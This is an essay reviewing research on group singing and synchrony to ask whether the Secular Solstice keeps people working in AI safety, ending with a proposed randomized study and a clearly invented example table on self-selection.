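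The other two experiments, with 96 and 105 people, were closer to a Solstice. The participants lived in the United States and listened to "O Canada" on headphones. Some sang the title words in time with each other, and some also moved plastic cups to the music. Others heard the anthem at different speeds, so they sang and moved out of time, and a final group listened in silence. In the third experiment, they then played a game with ten tokens a round. A token was worth 50 cents to the player who kept it, but a token in the shared pot paid 25 cents to each of the three players. People who had sung in time gave more to the pot over most of the game. They also kept giving through all five rounds, while people who had sung out of time gave less as the game went on. Singing alone had as much effect as singing and moving.

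Rennung and Göritz (2016), in *Prosocial Consequences of Interpersonal Synchrony*, combined 60 similar experiments. People who had done or felt something in time with others scored 0.48 standard deviations higher on friendly attitudes and behaviour than people who hadn't, which is a medium-sized effect. A standard deviation measures how much people typically differ from the average. Mogan, Fischer and Bulbulia (2017) pooled 42 studies with 4,327 participants and also found a medium effect on behaviour and a somewhat smaller one on how bonded people felt.

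However, many of the experimenters knew which group each person was in and may have treated the groups differently without meaning to. In 17 experiments where the experimenter knew this, Rennung and Göritz found an effect on behaviour of 0.63. In the nine where the experimenter didn't know or wasn't present, the effect was 0.07, which is indistinguishable from zero. The effect on attitudes also fell, from 0.60 to 0.31, but didn't disappear.

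The participants may also have known what was supposed to happen. For *Expectancy Effects Threaten the Inferential Validity of Synchrony-Prosociality Research* (2022), Atwood, Schachner and Mehr asked 216 people to read about the walking experiment and predict how the walkers would feel. These readers predicted that walking in step would make people more connected and trusting but no happier, as the original experiment had found. Atwood and colleagues also point to two attempts to repeat the "O Canada" token experiment with experimenters who didn't know which group each participant was in. Neither found any increase in cooperation or trust.

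Tunçgenç, Bamford and colleagues (2023), in *The Synchrony-Prosociality Link Cannot Be Explained Away as Expectancy Effect*, replied with studies that are harder to explain by expectancy. In one, 14-month-old babies were more helpful after someone had bounced them in time with another person, even though different experimenters did the bouncing and tested helpfulness. In a virtual-reality study, adults felt closer to computer-generated figures that moved in time with them, and neither they nor the experimenters knew who was in which group. Doing things in time with others therefore probably does make people feel closer, but it's still doubtful how much it changes what adults do.

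Organisers may not mind if some of the closeness comes from expectation, since guests who feel at home because they expected to are still better off. It matters more if singing works no better than whatever else people might have done that evening. Rennung and Göritz found no clear advantage over other kinds of interaction, such as solving a puzzle together, though they had only four direct comparisons. The causation can also run the other way. In *Work together, move together*, Scheer, Bowling and colleagues (2025) gave 34 pairs of people a jigsaw puzzle and then put them on trampolines facing each other. Pairs who had done the puzzle together jumped more in time than pairs who had worked separately. People at a Solstice may likewise sing well together just because they already like each other.

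Singing may bring a new group together faster than other shared activities do. Pearce, Launay and Dunbar (2015), in *The ice-breaker effect*, followed 135 adults in newly formed evening classes for seven months. Four classes learned singing, and three did crafts or creative writing. Each person rated their closeness to the class from 1 to 7 before and after a session. In the first month, closeness rose by 1.80 points during a singing session and 0.57 points during a craft or writing session. By the seventh month, the other classes had caught up. The comparison isn't strict, because people chose their own classes and only a little over half answered at all three stages of the study.

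If the pattern holds for Solstice, newcomers have the most to gain. Someone who has just moved to Berkeley might feel at home after one night instead of several months, while colleagues who eat lunch together every day would have become close anyway. *Endogenous oxytocin, cortisol, and testosterone in response to group singing* is consistent with this. It found that people felt more connected after singing together than after speaking together, but the researchers thought existing relationships and the intimacy of the conversation probably mattered more.

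### The nearest thing to a study of Solstice

Sunday Assembly, the church for nonbelievers, is similar enough to Solstice to compare. Charles, van Mulukom and colleagues (2021), in *United on Sunday*, surveyed 49 people at four of its British gatherings and 50 people at four Christian churches, before and after a single service. They asked how connected people felt to the others, how much they liked and trusted them, and how much they had in common. The average score at Sunday Assembly rose from 4.27 to 4.96 out of 7. It also rose at the churches, where it started higher.

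The difference between the two increases only just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance, so this is weak evidence that the services work equally well. The churchgoers were also 18 years older on average. More importantly, the study had no comparison group that spent the same morning at a café or a lecture, so it can't show that the ritual did more than ordinary company would have. Everyone had chosen to be there, and the second questionnaire came straight after the service, so it measured how people felt as they left. Most of them had no career decisions to make that day.

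At Sunday Assembly, the people whose mood improved most tended to grow closest to the others. This might not carry over to Solstice, which is meant to make people sad for much of the evening. But happiness doesn't seem to be essential, since the people who sang "O Canada" in time were no happier than the rest, and some anthropologists think that frightening or painful rituals bind people especially tightly. Charles and colleagues also found that closeness rose more among people who had felt awe or a connection to something bigger than themselves. Solstice's songs about stars and people not yet born are meant to evoke these feelings.

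### From feeling close to staying in the field

For the Solstice to keep people in a job as difficult as AI safety for many years, the feeling it produces would have to last, or lead to friendships that last. The main ceremony is held once a year, and research on churchgoing suggests that frequency matters. Charles and colleagues cite a review concluding that many of the health benefits of attending services hold up best when people go at least once a month.

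A well-known study of 19th-century American communes is the best evidence on whether ritual holds a group together for years. Communes have a problem with members who eat the food and leave the work to others. One theory is that demanding rules help because people who aren't serious won't put up with them, which leaves members who can trust each other. Sosis and Bressler (2003), in *Cooperation and Commune Longevity*, tested this by collecting the rules and ritual requirements of 83 communes and comparing how long the strict and lenient ones survived.

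Stricter religious communes lasted longer, as the theory predicts, but strictness made no such difference among secular ones. Rees (2009), in *Why religious communes succeed and secular ones fail*, suggests that a secular member's only rewards are in this world, such as living among friends they can trust, and these have to outweigh the burden of the rules. A believer may expect other rewards as well. This explanation is plausible, but the study was historical. Communes chose their own rules, and those that chose strict ones may have differed in other ways that helped them survive.

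Solstice makes hardly any demands compared with a commune, so being secular doesn't necessarily mean it can't keep people committed. Tickets are cheap and the ceremony takes one evening, although people who fly in from abroad pay a good deal more. Arnold has suggested that the main demand is emotional, because guests sit through uncomfortable truths, and that doing so partly proves to them that they are committed. If the finding about secular communes does apply, making the evening harder to sit through won't make people more loyal, and a grim programme would need some other justification.

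The study also measured how long communes lasted, which isn't the same as how long individual members stayed. A commune or a research field can survive for decades while people come and go.

Growing close to people at Solstice doesn't necessarily keep someone in AI safety work. The guests include programmers, musicians and parents with no job in the field. Someone who leaves the field can come back next December and sing with the same friends, which is good for them but gives them no reason to stay in the job. Sharing an office with people who work on the same problem probably does much more to keep someone in the field than singing together does.

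### What attendees say

The direct evidence from Solstice is mostly testimony. The strongest is Arnold's account of how preparing the first Solstice changed his feelings, but he doubted that one evening had done as much for his guests.

Tchetchetkine told Royster that the event can be "heavy and cathartic and joyful" and feels sacred in a way. Helping to produce it for ten years shows commitment to Solstice, but doesn't necessarily show commitment to AI safety work. Amanda Luce felt that the 2025 service was for people like her. It moved Mowshowitz to tears, but he was already writing about AI almost every day, and he didn't say that he would have stopped without it. None of them says that Solstice kept them in a job they were about to leave.

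The Solstice may have kept some people in AI safety work without anyone recording it. A researcher who was thinking of quitting and changed their mind after the event might never write about it, or might not know why they stayed. Someone who quit after a miserable evening there would also have little reason to tell the organisers.

The 2025 guest list included researchers from AI companies and nonprofits, but it is better evidence of who attends than of how the evening affects them. Royster doesn't say how many of the researchers work on safety, and Google DeepMind and Anthropic also employ people to make AI more capable. A list from one year also can't show who has stayed in the field. That would require lists from several years and information about what happened to the people who stopped coming.

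No study seems to have examined how Solstice affects people's careers, their donations or how long they stay in AI safety. The published results of the feedback forms are about the evening itself. A community survey that asked about both attendance and work would be useful, but people who are already committed may be more likely to attend, which would make it hard to isolate the effect of Solstice.

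### The people who would have stayed anyway

A survey could easily find that people who go to Solstice are much more likely to be working on AI safety two years later, even if the event had no effect. Here is an example with invented numbers.

In a hypothetical group of 1,000 people who work on AI safety, half are firmly committed and half are wavering. In two years, 90% of the committed and 60% of the waverers will still be in the field. In this example, Solstice changes nobody's mind, but it appeals more to the committed, so 80% of them go and only 20% of the waverers do.

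| Invented example | Committed | Wavering | Total | Still in the field after two years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Went to Solstice | 400 | 100 | 500 | 420 (84%) |
| Didn't go | 100 | 400 | 500 | 330 (66%) |

The survey would show a gap of 18 percentage points even though the group singing had no effect, because people who were already more committed were more likely to buy tickets. Comparing equally committed people would remove the gap, but researchers can't observe commitment directly. Asking people about it beforehand helps only to the extent that they know how committed they are.

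The bias could also run the other way. If frightened and exhausted people are more drawn to an evening about facing the dark, attendees might leave the field more often than others even if Solstice helped them. Someone who changes career may also move away from Berkeley and therefore stop attending, which would make it look as though they had stopped attending before changing career.

### Staying at the wrong work

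Even if Solstice does keep people in AI safety, that is good only if their work is useful. The laboratory games don't test this, because the experimenters designed them so that cooperation would earn the group more money. A token was worth 75 cents to the group in the shared pot and only 50 cents to someone who kept it. If each token in the pot had instead paid the group 30 cents in total, and the players hadn't known, the people who had sung together might well have given more and ended up poorer.

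Nobody can tell from a card like that how valuable an AI safety project is, and the guests at Solstice disagree about it. Yudkowsky's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, as Royster summarises it, argues that companies trying to build superintelligent AI will by default lose control of it. Yudkowsky spoke at the 2025 event to an audience that included researchers from two leading AI companies. If he is right, some of the audience may have gone back to work that makes things worse, while some of the people who agree with him are probably putting their effort into the wrong plan if he is wrong. A ritual that made every guest more determined would strengthen both groups even though at least one of them is mistaken.

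Closeness could also make a mistake harder to notice. Rennung and Göritz counted conformity as one of the friendly behaviours that synchrony might increase, and noted that it can be bad for people outside the group. In 2011, a reader warned Arnold about singing a mistaken belief for ten years. A researcher who has wept beside their colleagues over a danger may find it harder to tell them the danger is smaller than they think, or that their project won't reduce it. But people often take criticism better from friends. The Litany of Tarski is also meant to guard against overlooking mistakes, though nobody seems to have tested whether reciting it helps.

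Other harms, most obviously despair, would directly weaken commitment. A few people left the 2025 event partway through, and one who stayed went home angry and sad. Someone who comes to feel that extinction is nearly certain could reasonably question spending their last good years debugging experiments. Others respond to the same belief by working harder, as Arnold has, and it isn't clear which reaction is more common.

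Working harder can also lead to burnout. Some guests in 2019 were upset because the evening reminded them that they could be achieving more. If someone like this gives up their weekends and burns out by summer, a survey in January would still count them as one of the event's successes. There are no figures on burnout among people who attend Solstice, so this is only a possibility.

An evening for pessimists might also drive away people who put the risk lower. At least one critic stayed away in 2025 because of the pessimism, though Tchetchetkine, whose p(doom) is lower, is still involved. Losing such people would be a loss to AI safety, because a 5% chance of human extinction is reason enough to work on the problem, and people who believe the risk is 5% are well placed to notice weak arguments that it is 90%.

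Leaving isn't always a failure. Some people are unsuited to the work, and others would do more good elsewhere or need to look after a sick parent. In 2025, Arnold looked for someone outside the field to give a speech but couldn't find a speaker. If a speech like that helped three unhappy researchers leave, the field's retention figures would get worse, but the researchers might be much better off.

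### How to find out

The best way to remove self-selection is a lottery. Berkeley's organisers, who filled their theatre in 2025, could set some tickets aside for a study. Researchers would recruit people who work on AI safety and would be glad to go but haven't decided, then randomly assign them to three groups. The first would be offered a free ticket and help with travel, the second would get a long dinner with the same number of strangers and friends, and the third would get nothing until the following year. Without the dinner group, researchers might credit the ritual with an effect that any good evening would have had.

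Some people with tickets would stay at home, but the researchers should still count them with the group that got the offer. Counting only those who went would again put the keenest people on one side of the comparison.

Before the event, everyone would report how close they felt to others in the field, how many hours they worked, how much they donated and what their p(doom) was, and fill in a standard burnout questionnaire. The researchers would ask again after a week, six months and two years. Someone who didn't know which group each person was in would check where that person was working, since people's accounts of their own careers may be biased.

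Tracking when effects appear, and in whom, would help researchers tell the possible harms apart. Despair should show up early as low mood and a rising p(doom), before people leave. Burnout would look like success at first, with people working longer hours at six months but leaving by two years. If Solstice puts off people with lower estimates of risk, the harm should be greatest among those who started with a low p(doom), so researchers would have to record each person's estimate beforehand.

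Judgment is harder to measure. One test would be to give each person new evidence about their own line of research, favourable for half of them and unfavourable for the rest, and measure how far their opinion moved. People with good judgment should respond to both kinds. If Solstice attendees responded to good news as much as others did but less to bad news, the evening would have made them more attached to their work without making them better at choosing it. Independent reviewers could also rate the projects people moved to, so that leaving a poor project for a better one didn't count as giving up.

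The main obstacle to testing this is sample size. Suppose 80% of people normally stay in the field for two years and Solstice raises this to 90%. By a standard calculation, researchers would need about 200 people in each group to have a good chance of detecting the difference. If Solstice only raised the figure to 85%, they would need about 900 in each group, and no Solstice has drawn that many people. They would have to combine data from several cities and years, and the programmes would differ each time. A study of a single winter could much more easily detect a change in how close people feel than a change in their careers.

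Organisers already send out feedback forms. In the meantime, they could take the much simpler step of asking the same people a year later what they are working on and whether the evening had anything to do with it. This wouldn't solve the problem of self-selection, but it might identify researchers who quit soon after the event.
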